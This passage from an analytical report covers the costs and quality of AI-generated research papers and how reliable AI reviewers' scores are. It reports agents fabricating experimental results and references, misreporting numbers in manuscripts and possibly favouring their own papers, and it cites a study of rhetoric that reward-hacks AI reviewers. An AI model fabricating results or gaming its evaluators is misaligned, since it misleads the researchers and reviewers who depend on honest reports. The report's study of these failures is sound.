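They argue that their results make complex, specialised research systems unnecessary. They tested more powerful hardware with only one agent, Codex, and it didn't help. When Codex repeated the eight topics that needed graphics processors, this time using faster processors, its average score from AI reviewers that could see the code was 4.26, compared with 4.50 before, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that their system's scores rose when it could try more experiments. Extra computing power may help only if a system uses it to test more ideas or correct more mistakes.

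A paper can also be cheap because the agent skipped some of the work. Kimi Code was the fastest of the three agents, at about four hours a paper, and it sometimes invented results instead of running the experiments.

### The cost of a paper that passes

A group that wants a publishable paper also has to pay for the ones that fail. Its cost per passing paper is

cost per passing paper = cost per paper written / share of papers that pass

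FARS has the best data for this calculation because human reviewers read most of its papers. The table counts a paper as passing if its scores averaged 6, the acceptance threshold.

| FARS papers counted | Papers | Passed | Share | Cost per passing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, counting unreviewed ones as failures | 166 | 16 | 10% | $11,600 |
| All reviewed papers | 140 | 16 | 11% | $9,800 |
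| Papers with one review | 45 | 14 | 31% | $3,600 |
| Papers with two or three reviews | 95 | 2 | 2% | $53,200 |

The cost per passing paper is about $9,800 if one favourable review is enough, and about $53,000 if the calculation uses only papers with at least two reviews. Most of the difference comes from the scoring. No reviewer gave any paper more than a 6, so a paper with two or three reviews could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, while a paper with one review needed just one.

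Only two of the 95 papers with two or three reviews received a 6 from every reviewer. The 95 papers received 237 reviews in total, 36 of which gave a 6. If those 36 had been scattered at random, about one paper would have received only sixes, so the reviews provide little evidence that these two papers were better than the others. A third or fourth review of every paper would probably have raised the cost per passing paper further, even if the papers themselves were unchanged.

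A real conference would be less strict in this respect, since an area chair can accept a paper despite one unfavourable review. Tang and colleagues describe three papers that each scored 6, 6 and 4. Counting those as passes would reduce the $53,000 figure to about $21,000, and counting any others with similar scores would reduce it further.

The sample is also small. With two passes in 95, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7.4%, which puts the cost per passing paper between about $15,000 and $440,000. Reviewers also chose which papers to read, so the 26 papers that nobody reviewed may have been less appealing than the rest. These reviewers followed slightly different rules from ICLR's, so a 6 from them doesn't mean ICLR would have accepted the paper. A passing FARS paper probably cost from several thousand dollars to several tens of thousands, rather than $1,120.

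The same calculation gives a lower figure for The AI Scientist's workshop trial, though the standard was also lower. One of the team's three submissions scored above the threshold, so at $140 per submission, the passing paper cost $420. But the team had made 30 experimental attempts at the three chosen ideas before selecting what to submit. If each attempt cost $140, the total was $4,200. This may be too high, because part of the $140 pays for writing, or too low, because it leaves out attempts at other ideas. Clune's estimate may also be for newer models than the ones that wrote the workshop papers.

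ResearchArena has no cost per passing paper, because Zhang and colleagues judged that none of its 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. If more than about 2.5% of such papers were good enough, 117 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. At $9 a paper, a 2.5% pass rate would mean about $350 per passing paper, so the real cost is probably higher. This rough minimum is far below the FARS figures, so ResearchArena could be the cheaper way to get a good paper, but the data don't show whether it is.

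The cost of a passing paper also depends on who reviews it. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which saw only the manuscripts, gave 8 of Claude Code's 39 papers a score of 6 or more. Dividing the web page's $200 figure for Claude Code by those 8 papers gives $25 per passing paper.

### People's time

The cost estimates for the 2024 AI Scientist, FARS and ResearchArena all leave out people's time. Some of that time is spent before a run starts, such as writing templates for the 2024 AI Scientist or setting up the software for FARS. The cost of this work per paper falls as a group generates more papers with the same setup.

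Selection and checking don't become cheaper in the same way, because someone has to look at each paper, as the team did to choose three of 37 drafts for the workshop trial. In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues warned that the system may carry out an idea incorrectly in ways that are hard to notice, and advised readers to check the code before trusting a result. The $15 cost of a paper therefore doesn't include the cost of checking whether it is right.

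Analemma's staff checked only the few FARS papers that they posted to arXiv. The company relied on volunteers to judge the papers' quality. It selected 88 people from 583 applications, and 55 of them wrote the 282 reviews that Tang and colleagues analysed. These reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw results, and were instructed to check the papers against them.

If a review takes three hours and an hour of a researcher's time is worth $50, the time spent on the FARS reviews would be worth roughly $42,000. That is $300 for each reviewed paper, or about a quarter of what the paper cost to generate.

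Checking the ResearchArena papers probably cost much more than generating them. Two team members examined each paper and its code, results and reviews. If each person spent just one hour per paper, the checking took 234 hours. At $50 an hour, that time was worth $11,700, almost 12 times the $1,000 cost of generating the papers.

### Costs passed on to conferences

A group can skip these checks and leave them to a conference's reviewers, who usually work unpaid. ICLR 2026 averaged 3.9 reviews per submission. At that rate, the 39 papers that Claude Code wrote for $200 would need about 152 reviews if someone submitted them all. If each review took three hours, the total would be about 456 hours, or more than 11 weeks of full-time work for one person.

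Lu and colleagues warned in 2024 that automatic submissions could overwhelm peer review. They repeated the warning in their 2026 paper and added that people could use AI systems that write papers to inflate their credentials. They withdrew their own workshop papers, but reviewers had already reviewed them.

Conferences were already struggling with growth. The number of papers roughly doubled in a year at both AAAI (for 2026) and ICLR (for 2027). These totals don't show how many came from AI systems. More researchers are entering the field, and AI also helps people write their own papers faster.

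Large numbers of weak submissions could also change which human papers get in. Many conferences accept a similar share of submissions each year, so a larger pool leads to more acceptances. If H people's papers and A generated papers compete, the conference accepts a share r of the total, and a of the generated papers succeed, then

acceptance rate for human papers = r + (rA − a) / H

If a conference keeps its overall acceptance rate fixed, the rate for human papers rises whenever generated papers do worse than average. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions and an acceptance rate of 27.4%. If all of those submissions were human and 5,000 generated papers were added, the conference would accept about 1,370 more papers. If 2% of the generated papers got in, which is the share of FARS papers that passed with two or three reviews, they would fill 100 of those places. The other 1,270 or so would go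 to human papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The acceptance rate for human papers would rise to 33.9% without any improvement in the papers.

Standards are more likely to fall as a side effect of many people submitting generated papers in the hope of getting some accepted than because authors submit weak papers on purpose to make room for their own. Doing so on purpose would be a poor bargain for most authors, because everyone else would share the benefit. In this example, a laboratory with 50 papers of its own would gain about three acceptances. At $9 a paper, the 5,000 extra submissions would cost it $45,000, or about $14,000 for each acceptance gained. At FARS's cost per paper, they would cost $5.6 million.

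The effect also depends on how the conference responds. If ICLR had kept the number of accepted papers at 5,355, the 100 generated papers that got in would have replaced 100 human ones, and the acceptance rate for human papers would have fallen slightly, to 26.9%. In both cases, reviewers would have had to write about 19,500 more reviews. If they spent less time on each one, decisions would probably become less reliable, and weak papers would have a better chance of being accepted.

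A submission fee would discourage cheap mass submission far more than careful work. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical $100 fee, using a 2% acceptance rate for both kinds of generated paper. The last row counts only the fee, because the cost of human research varies widely.

| Paper | Cost per accepted paper without the fee | With the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for $9 | $450 | $5,450 |
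| Generated for $1,120 | $56,000 | $61,000 |
| Human, accepted 27.4% of the time | Not counted | $365 more |

A $100 fee per paper would make the cheapest route about 12 times as expensive but add only 9% to the cost of a paper from a system like FARS. The money could pay reviewers. The fee would burden an unfunded student more than a company, so a conference might waive it for each author's first paper. Limiting the number of papers per author would avoid charging anyone, but a group could get around the limit by spreading its papers across more names.

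## Does a high score from an AI reviewer mean a good paper?

An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts passed eight of Claude Code's ResearchArena papers, but Zhang and colleagues judged that none of them met the standard of a leading conference. Researchers have now checked AI reviewers' scores for more than 250 AI-written papers by asking human experts to judge the same papers, comparing each paper with the files behind it, or doing both.

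### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

The AI reviewer that passed those papers is the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free website that comments on a paper and, if the user names ICLR as the target, scores it out of ten. Jiang and Ng write in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* that they built it to give authors faster feedback, after meeting a student whose paper had been rejected six times in three years.

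The program converts the paper to text, searches arXiv for related work and summarises the papers it rates most relevant. A language model then writes a review from the manuscript and these summaries. It doesn't receive the authors' code, logs or data.

The model marks the paper on seven qualities, such as originality, clarity and the soundness of the experiments, and a formula combines the marks into an overall score. Jiang and Ng set the weights in the formula by linear regression, which finds the weights that bring the results closest to a set of known scores, in this case the human scores of 150 ICLR 2025 submissions.

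They then tested the reviewer on 147 other submissions. Its scores correlated at 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.41 with each other. Its AUC, the chance that it scores an accepted paper above a rejected one, was 0.75. A single human score had an AUC of 0.84, but this comparison favors the human because the acceptance decisions were based partly on that score.

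Regression also pulls scores towards the middle. If the seven marks predict human scores only loosely, the formula's errors are smallest when its predictions stay near the average, so very high and very low scores become rare.

### ResearchArena's scores from the manuscript alone

The three ResearchArena agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and revised their drafts. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran the Stanford reviewer on 102 FARS papers and 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025.

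| Papers | Number | Average score | Recommended for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

The average score for Claude Code's papers fell between the averages for rejected and accepted human papers. It was just above 5.42, the average for human papers in ICLR's usual mix of acceptances and rejections. Judged by these scores alone, Claude Code's papers are about as good as a typical ICLR submission.

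But the AI reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' averages for the same 200 papers differed by 1.52 points (6.54 and 5.02). With only 39 papers, Claude Code's average has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, which is wide enough to include the AI reviewer's averages for both accepted and rejected human papers.

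Comparing 0.25 with 1.52 makes the AI reviewer look worse than it is, because regression pulls all its scores closer together. Comparing the gap with the spread of the scores is fairer. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the averages and spreads that Zhang and colleagues report imply that an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one about 60% of the time. That is better than chance but well below the 75% that Jiang and Ng found. One possible reason is that Jiang and Ng drew from all submissions, probably including weak papers that their authors later withdrew, which are easier to rank.

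Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the human papers that ICLR had rejected, but were recommended for acceptance less often (last column of the table). The Stanford reviewer doesn't give a yes-or-no decision, so the team read every review and recorded its recommendation, counting borderline and conditional acceptances as acceptances.

### What the code and logs showed

The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers, including their own, with access to the code, logs and saved results. Their instructions were to compare every number in a paper's tables with the results file, confirm that the code implemented the method described, and look up the references online.

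| Author | Score from manuscript | Score with code and logs | Fall | Paper didn't match files | Fabricated references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 0.85 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 0.42 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 0.86 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The last three columns come from the team's own inspection of the papers and files. A mismatch could be a number that differed from the saved results or a method missing from the code. "Fabricated references" includes real papers with invented authors or wrong details.

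The Stanford reviewer, which saw only the manuscripts, scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's. When reviewers could also see the files, the two scored almost the same. Claude Code's papers were about six times as likely as Codex's to misreport what the agent had done, while Codex's main weakness was small studies, which it often labelled as pilots. Anyone reading a manuscript can see that a study is small, but they can't tell a false number from a true one. A manuscript-only score therefore penalises an author who admits to a limited experiment more reliably than one who misreports a larger one.

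The worst case was a Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models. The Stanford reviewer gave it 5.30, the highest score of any Kimi Code paper. All three reviewers with access to the files gave it 0, the score for work that is trivial, wrong or fabricated.

A high score based on the manuscript was also a poor predictor of how a paper would do on closer inspection. The eight Claude Code papers that had scored 6 or more averaged 4.75 from reviewers who saw the files, compared with 4.56 for the other 31. One of the eight, about why methods for finding causes in data disagree, contained what the team considered a useful insight. But its results were weak, its experimental settings were chaotic, and it sometimes highlighted its own method where other methods had done better.

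When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher in fields that needed a graphics processor, such as computer vision, than in fields that didn't. When reviewers also had the files, Kimi Code scored half a point lower in the fields that needed one, and Codex scored about the same in both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

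The fall in scores is weaker evidence than the mismatches, because access to the files wasn't the only change. The second set of reviewers used other models and different instructions, which set the acceptance threshold at 8 and required automatic rejection if the numbers didn't match. These reviewers also varied greatly in strictness. Kimi Code gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2, while Codex gave them 2.9. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer in the second set, the papers' scores would have risen. To measure the effect of the files, the team would have needed the same reviewer to judge each paper with and without them.

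### How the agents marked their own papers

Zhang and colleagues also report the average mark that each agent gave to each author.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Claude Code and Codex gave their highest marks to their own papers, while Kimi Code gave its lowest marks to its own. The team attributes the differences mostly to how strict each reviewer was, rather than to self-preference.

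Differences in strictness explain why Kimi Code gave every author higher marks than Codex did, but not why reviewers ranked the same authors differently. Kimi Code, which had written none of these papers, rated Claude Code's 0.5 points above Codex's. Claude Code rated its own papers 0.6 points above Codex's, nearly the same gap. Codex rated its own papers 1.0 points above Claude Code's. That could be self-preference, or Codex may have given more weight to mismatched results, which were rare in its own papers.

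### The human review of FARS

Human reviewers have judged more papers from FARS than from any other system described here. The volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers in March and April 2026, and Tang and colleagues found that the average rating was 3.17, between "reject" and "borderline reject".

| Rating | Share of reviews | Reviews at this rating that flagged an integrity problem |
|---|---|---|
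| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | None | None |

The reviewers had to check for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented results, methods missing from the code and references that don't exist. In 39 papers (27.9%), at least one reviewer flagged a problem. Of the 22 reviews that described an invented method or comparison, 20 flagged it, but reviewers usually treated careless reasoning as an ordinary weakness instead of flagging it.

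Even FARS's best papers needed stronger evidence. All 50 reviews that gave a 6 criticised the experiments, most often for using too few datasets or not showing that a result would hold elsewhere. On a scale from 1 to 4, human reviewers gave the papers an average of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. The overall rating correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74) and least with presentation (0.45).

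The Stanford reviewer gave FARS much higher scores than the volunteers did, averaging 5.00 over 165 papers in Tang and colleagues' test and 5.06 over 102 papers in ResearchArena. Part of the gap of almost two points comes from a difference in rating scales. Jiang and Ng fitted their formula to ICLR's older scale, while the FARS volunteers used the 2026 scale, which has a 2 and a 4 where the older one had a 3 and a 5. Converting the volunteers' ratings to the older scale raises their average from 3.17 to about 3.99, which removes over 40% of the gap. This assumes that the volunteers would have chosen the matching label on the older scale.

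The remaining difference, about one point, has several possible causes:

- The volunteers could see the files, so they could mark a paper down for faults that the AI reviewer had no way to find.
- They knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.
- Their instructions told them not to penalise short papers and to value a well-tested negative result, which should have raised their scores.
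- The AI reviewer's formula seldom gives very low scores, so it would overrate the weakest papers even if it ranked them correctly.

The same formula also limits high scores. The Stanford reviewer gave only 1.8% of FARS papers a 6 or more, while 11.4% averaged 6 or more from the volunteers. Most of that 11.4% had only one review. With a cut-off of 6, the AI reviewer would have accepted fewer papers than the volunteers, even though its average score was higher.

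Its scores do contain some information. Tang and colleagues ran it on papers from six other systems, and the average scores ranged from 2.29 for the 2024 AI Scientist to 4.13 for DeepScientist, though only three DeepScientist papers were available. An AI reviewer may be able to distinguish broken papers from competent ones but still be unable to identify which competent papers are good.

Human reviewers disclosed using a language model for about three quarters of their reviews, mainly to polish the wording or summarise the paper.

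### MLReplicate

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) put AI-written papers through AI review, then asked humans to read the ones that passed. The study turned eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025 into short research briefs and gave each brief to six automated systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. Most of the systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Of 48 attempts, three produced nothing and eight produced papers that were too short.

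The remaining 37 papers went through the automated review process of a 2025 conference for AI scientists. Three AI reviewers judged each paper, and the conference accepted 10. Three human experts then reviewed each accepted paper, knowing that AI systems had written it. The systems' average human ratings ranged from reject to borderline reject, and 59% of the human reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

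The human reviewers probably missed some fabrication as well, which can happen when reviewers rely on the manuscript. CycleResearcher invents any experimental results it reports, but the human reviewers reported fabrication least often for its papers, in 33% of reviews.

The AI and human overall ratings of the 10 papers had a correlation of only 0.29. The correlation was much higher for soundness (0.77) and significance (0.84). But with only 10 papers, the true correlation for the overall rating could plausibly be between about −0.4 and 0.8. All 10 had also passed the AI review, and leaving out the papers the AI reviewers rated lowest tends to lower the correlation.

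Gaddipati and colleagues suggest that AI review may be suitable for a rough first selection but not for a final judgement. Their trial provides stronger evidence against using it for final judgements than for using it to make a first selection, because no human read the 27 papers that the AI reviewers rejected.

### When AI reviewers agree with each other

When there are too few human reviewers to check every score, one possible substitute is to see whether several AI reviewers agree. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, used this approach on 75 AI-written papers. They took 15 research proposals by FARS and the papers it had written from them, then had four other systems write papers on the same subjects: the two versions of The AI Scientist, CycleResearcher, and Data-to-Paper, which starts from a dataset.

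GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored every paper from 1 to 5. Gemini's and Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.907, while GPT-5.4's rankings had a correlation of about 0.32 with each of the other two. Ravideshik and Kejriwal conclude that the agreement between Gemini and Claude validates their method and that GPT-5.4 used different criteria.

The individual scores suggest a simpler explanation, that Claude and Gemini agreed closely mostly because both rated FARS's papers above those from the other systems. Claude gave a 1 to all 60 papers from the other systems, and Gemini gave a 1 to all but one of them. Both gave the FARS papers an average of 2.47. GPT-5.4 gave most papers in both groups a 2, so its ranking was unlikely to match theirs.

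Among the 15 FARS papers alone, the pattern reverses. The correlation between Gemini and Claude falls to about 0.17, while GPT-5.4's is 0.57 with Gemini and 0.53 with Claude. These figures are unreliable because there are so few papers and most scores were 2 or 3, but they give no reason to treat GPT-5.4 as the outlier. At Agents4Science, Bianchi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of AI reviewers, and Gemini's scores were the furthest from the human experts'.

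Even real agreement between AI reviewers wouldn't prove that they were right, because they could share a taste or overlook the same faults. Suppose again that a score is the sum of quality, taste and noise, each with the same variance. The scores of two reviewers with the same taste would have a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.33 if their tastes were independent. Each reviewer's scores would have a correlation of 0.58 with quality in both cases, so the closer agreement wouldn't mean that either reviewer was better at finding good papers.

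AI reviewers may agree because they all judge papers well or because they share the same preferences, and only an outside standard, such as human scores, can show which. Ravideshik and Kejriwal had no human scores for the papers they used, so their study can't show whether the three models ranked the papers correctly.

### Noisy human scores and newer models

Human judgement is an imperfect standard too, as the NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed. Jiang and Ng's AI reviewer agreed with a human about as well as another human did, by their measure, so a low correlation may be due as much to the human scores as to the AI's.

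However, random disagreement can't explain everything. It largely averages out over 282 reviews, so it probably didn't cause a one-point difference in FARS's average score. Whether a number in a paper matches the results file is also a matter of fact rather than opinion.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares how well human and AI reviews predicted the same noisy acceptance decisions at ICLR 2026, where some reviewers submitted AI-generated reviews. For 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.751 for the average AI score. Using all the reviews together gave 0.879. The human advantage may be partly artificial, because ICLR warned area chairs about reviews that looked machine-written, and the chairs may have given those less weight.

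Later tests with newer models give mixed results. In October 2026, *Style over Substance?* compared three models with human reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. It measured agreement as 1 minus the distance between a model's score and the average human score, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Reviewer | Closeness to the human average |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.882 |
| Another human reviewer | 0.835 |
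| GPT-5.5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.791 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average score than a human did, but a reviewer that gave every paper a middling score would also seldom be far from the average, and it would be useless for choosing between papers. At separating accepted papers from rejected ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.71, no better than the 0.75 of the older Stanford reviewer, which was tested on different papers.

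The reviewer that Vats and colleagues built had a correlation of 0.57 with average human ratings when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 0.48 when it ran on MiniMax M2.7. The first figure looks much better than the Stanford reviewer's 0.42, but that was a correlation with one human, and an average is less noisy. If an AI reviewer has a correlation of r with one human, and any two humans have a correlation of ρ with each other, then

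correlation with the average of k humans = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With r = 0.42, ρ = 0.41 and four human reviewers, this gives 0.56. The newer reviewer therefore appears to be about as good as the Stanford one, though the two were tested on different papers.

Some models are clearly better than others at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher, while a Llama and a Qwen model scored the two groups almost the same.

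As with the Automated Reviewer, the prompt strongly affects how strict newer models are. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reports that, with a standard prompt, five AI reviewers scored 120 ICLR papers between 0.4 and 2.9 points above the human average. With a strict prompt, three of the five scored below that average. The most generous, a Gemini 3.5 model, dropped from 7.7 to 6.5, which was closer to the human average, but its correlation with the human ratings stayed at about 0.45, so it was not noticeably better at ranking papers. An AI reviewer's score of 6 therefore can't be interpreted without comparing its scores under the same prompt with human scores.

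These later tests all used papers submitted to ICLR, where invented results are probably much rarer than in the ResearchArena papers. A reviewer could rank such papers fairly well and still overrate AI-written ones. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by matching 390 AI-written papers from FARS and Agents4Science with human papers that addressed similar problems and had been accepted by leading venues. Counting ties as half, the AI Scientist's reviewer, running on Qwen2.5-32B, scored the human paper higher in 62% of pairs and CycleReviewer did so in 69%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

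Oh and colleagues got better results from a far simpler test, which measured the share of each paper's sections, tables and figures that no other section mentioned. The AI-written paper had the larger share in about 90% of pairs. This measure detects a habit of AI authors rather than bad science, although a score combining it with five similar measures also tended to be worse for human papers that ICLR reviewers had rated poorly. Both AI reviewers in this comparison used small models from 2024, so stronger models may do considerably better.

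## Does the favour come from the shared model family, from AI style or from leniency?

An AI reviewer may overrate an AI-written paper because it overrates weak papers in general, because it favours the way AI models write, or because a model from its own family wrote the paper. Using a reviewer model from another developer would help only in the last case.

Each cause predicts a different result when a reviewer compares papers of equal quality.

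| Cause | AI-written paper against a human one | Paper by the reviewer's own family against one by another AI family |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards weak papers | Same score | Same score |
| Taste for AI style (pro-AI bias) | AI-written paper scores higher | Same score |
| Shared family | Higher only if the reviewer's family wrote it | Own family scores higher |

Leniency can shrink the score gap between a weak paper and a strong one, but it can't make the weak paper score above the strong one. It can still look like favouritism, because AI-written papers have mostly been weaker than human ones and so gain more from a lenient reviewer. To rule out leniency, a study has to hold quality constant. To distinguish a preference for AI style from a preference for the reviewer's own model family, it also needs AI authors and AI reviewers from more than one family.

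### Leniency in real conference reviews

In the largest study of the question, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, using real reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and ICML in 2025. They asked whether reviewers who used AI were especially lenient towards authors who used AI.

To detect AI text, they compared each document's words with those typical of human abstracts and of AI paraphrases of such abstracts. For each sentence x, the method calculates P(x), its probability given human word frequencies, and Q(x), its probability given AI word frequencies. It then finds the AI share of the document, α, that makes this sum over all sentences as large as possible:

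Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

The team labelled a paper or review "AI-assisted" if α was above 0.15 and "human" otherwise. The AI word frequencies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may miss text from other models.

ICLR keeps rejected papers and their reviews public, so the main analysis covers its 74,414 pairs. These are the average ratings on the ten-point scale:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
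|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but they added 0.38 points more to AI-assisted papers. Part of that could come from differences between research fields, since some fields use more AI and also tend to get lower ratings. The team therefore fitted a regression:

rating = β₀ + β₁ (if the paper is AI-assisted) + β₂ (if the review is) + β₃ (if both are) + an adjustment for the research area

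β₃ is the extra favour that AI-assisted reviews show to AI-assisted papers. The estimate was again 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53), so differences between fields did not cause this favour.

The regression still compares different papers, and the AI-assisted papers that happened to get AI-assisted reviews may have been better than the others. To remove that problem, the team took the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average AI-assisted rating. The difference was 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for human papers. The extra favour towards AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

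Leniency can explain the remaining favour. The team used one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and left that review out of the comparison. AI-assisted reviews gave ratings 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did for papers rated 3 or lower on this measure, but about the same ratings for better papers.

Suppose that AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in the lowest group and nothing to the rest. In the team's sample, 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in that group, compared with 28% of the human papers. Even without favouritism, the AI-assisted papers would gain about 0.11 points more on average than the human papers, slightly more than the 0.096 difference the team measured.

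When the team repeated the within-paper comparison at each quality level, the extra leniency was not significant at any level and was slightly negative for papers rated 6. The regression also showed no significant effect among accepted papers.

This is good evidence against a large bias, but not against a small one. The quality groups contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers each, too few to detect an effect of a tenth of a point. Some results also suggest a bias. Separate regressions for each group still showed a statistically significant extra favour of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality. At NeurIPS 2025, where nearly all the public papers were accepted, the extra favour was 0.18 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.031). With so many tests, one result like that could easily be chance, but the team's explanation doesn't account for it.

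### GPT-4o as the only reviewer

A person who uses AI to write a review can still choose the rating. To test a model on its own, the team had GPT-4o review 60 AI-assisted and 480 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. It rated the AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and the human-written papers 1.62 points higher, which looks like a 0.63-point favour towards AI-assisted papers.

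GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that gave every paper the same score would appear to favour whichever group human reviewers had rated lower. Human reviewers at ICLR 2025 rated AI-assisted papers about 0.9 points below human-written ones, so a constant score would have produced an apparent favour of about 0.9 points. The measured figure was smaller, which suggests that GPT-4o rated the AI-assisted papers slightly lower than the human-written ones. Among accepted papers, where human ratings of the two groups are similar, the apparent favour disappeared.

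A newer model showed the same leniency on papers that are very unlikely to contain AI text. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023 papers submitted before ChatGPT's release. The prompt told the model to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths. It also included an example paper for each possible rating, which all of that paper's human reviewers had given it. GPT-5-mini still overrated papers that human reviewers had rated low, but its ratings of better papers were closer to theirs.

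However, a model's leniency can vary. When Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave GPT-4o the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked for an area chair's decision, it accepted only 44. The real area chairs had accepted 107, including all 44.

### What conference data cannot settle

The conference data provide little evidence about papers written entirely by an AI system. The team counted a paper as AI-assisted if about a sixth of its text resembled AI writing, which may only mean that the authors had a model polish their English. The team also didn't know which model had helped with any paper or review, so the data can't show whether it matters that a paper and its review involved the same model family.

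The reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous anyway. Human ratings also may not be a neutral standard. In the lowest quality group, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point below human-written ones. If some of that gap was prejudice against AI writing, an AI-assisted review could seem lenient only because it lacked that prejudice.

### AI-written papers on matched topics

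*LLM-REVal* comes closer to the case of an AI reviewing an AI-written paper. It took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had an AI system write a paper from each one's keywords. DeepSeek-R1 produced the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. In a 2026 revision, three newer models reviewed both the human and the AI papers.

| Reviewer | Average, human papers | Average, AI papers | Human paper scored higher | AI paper scored higher |
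|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

ICLR had accepted 41 of the human papers, so they were not a weak sample. The AI papers contained no real findings because the system, to save money, predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. The team capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper. A reviewer with only the manuscript could not have known this, but any preference for the AI papers was based on how they described research that nobody had done.

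Leniency alone can't explain these results if the human papers were at least as good as the AI ones. To check, the team asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. The judges chose the human paper in 56.7% of the judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

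Those percentages correspond to 17, 10 and 3 of 30 judgements. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would happen about a quarter of the time. The team picked the pairs in which the AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the AI paper, so the result is weak evidence about the other 85 pairs. The judgements show that people didn't share the AI reviewers' clearest preferences, but not that they would usually prefer the human paper.

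*LLM-REVal* ran a second test, on style, in which a model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the reported results. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 with 40% of the text reworded. Clearer English might deserve a slightly higher score, but the gain is about as large as the advantage of the AI-written papers in the table.

AI reviewers also scored human papers that exposed failures or risks of AI models 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though the team had paired papers with equal human ratings. The AI author kept a positive tone in its abstracts even on such subjects. Some of the apparent preference for AI prose may therefore be a preference for optimism, which a human author could also satisfy.

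### Physics proposals with several AI authors

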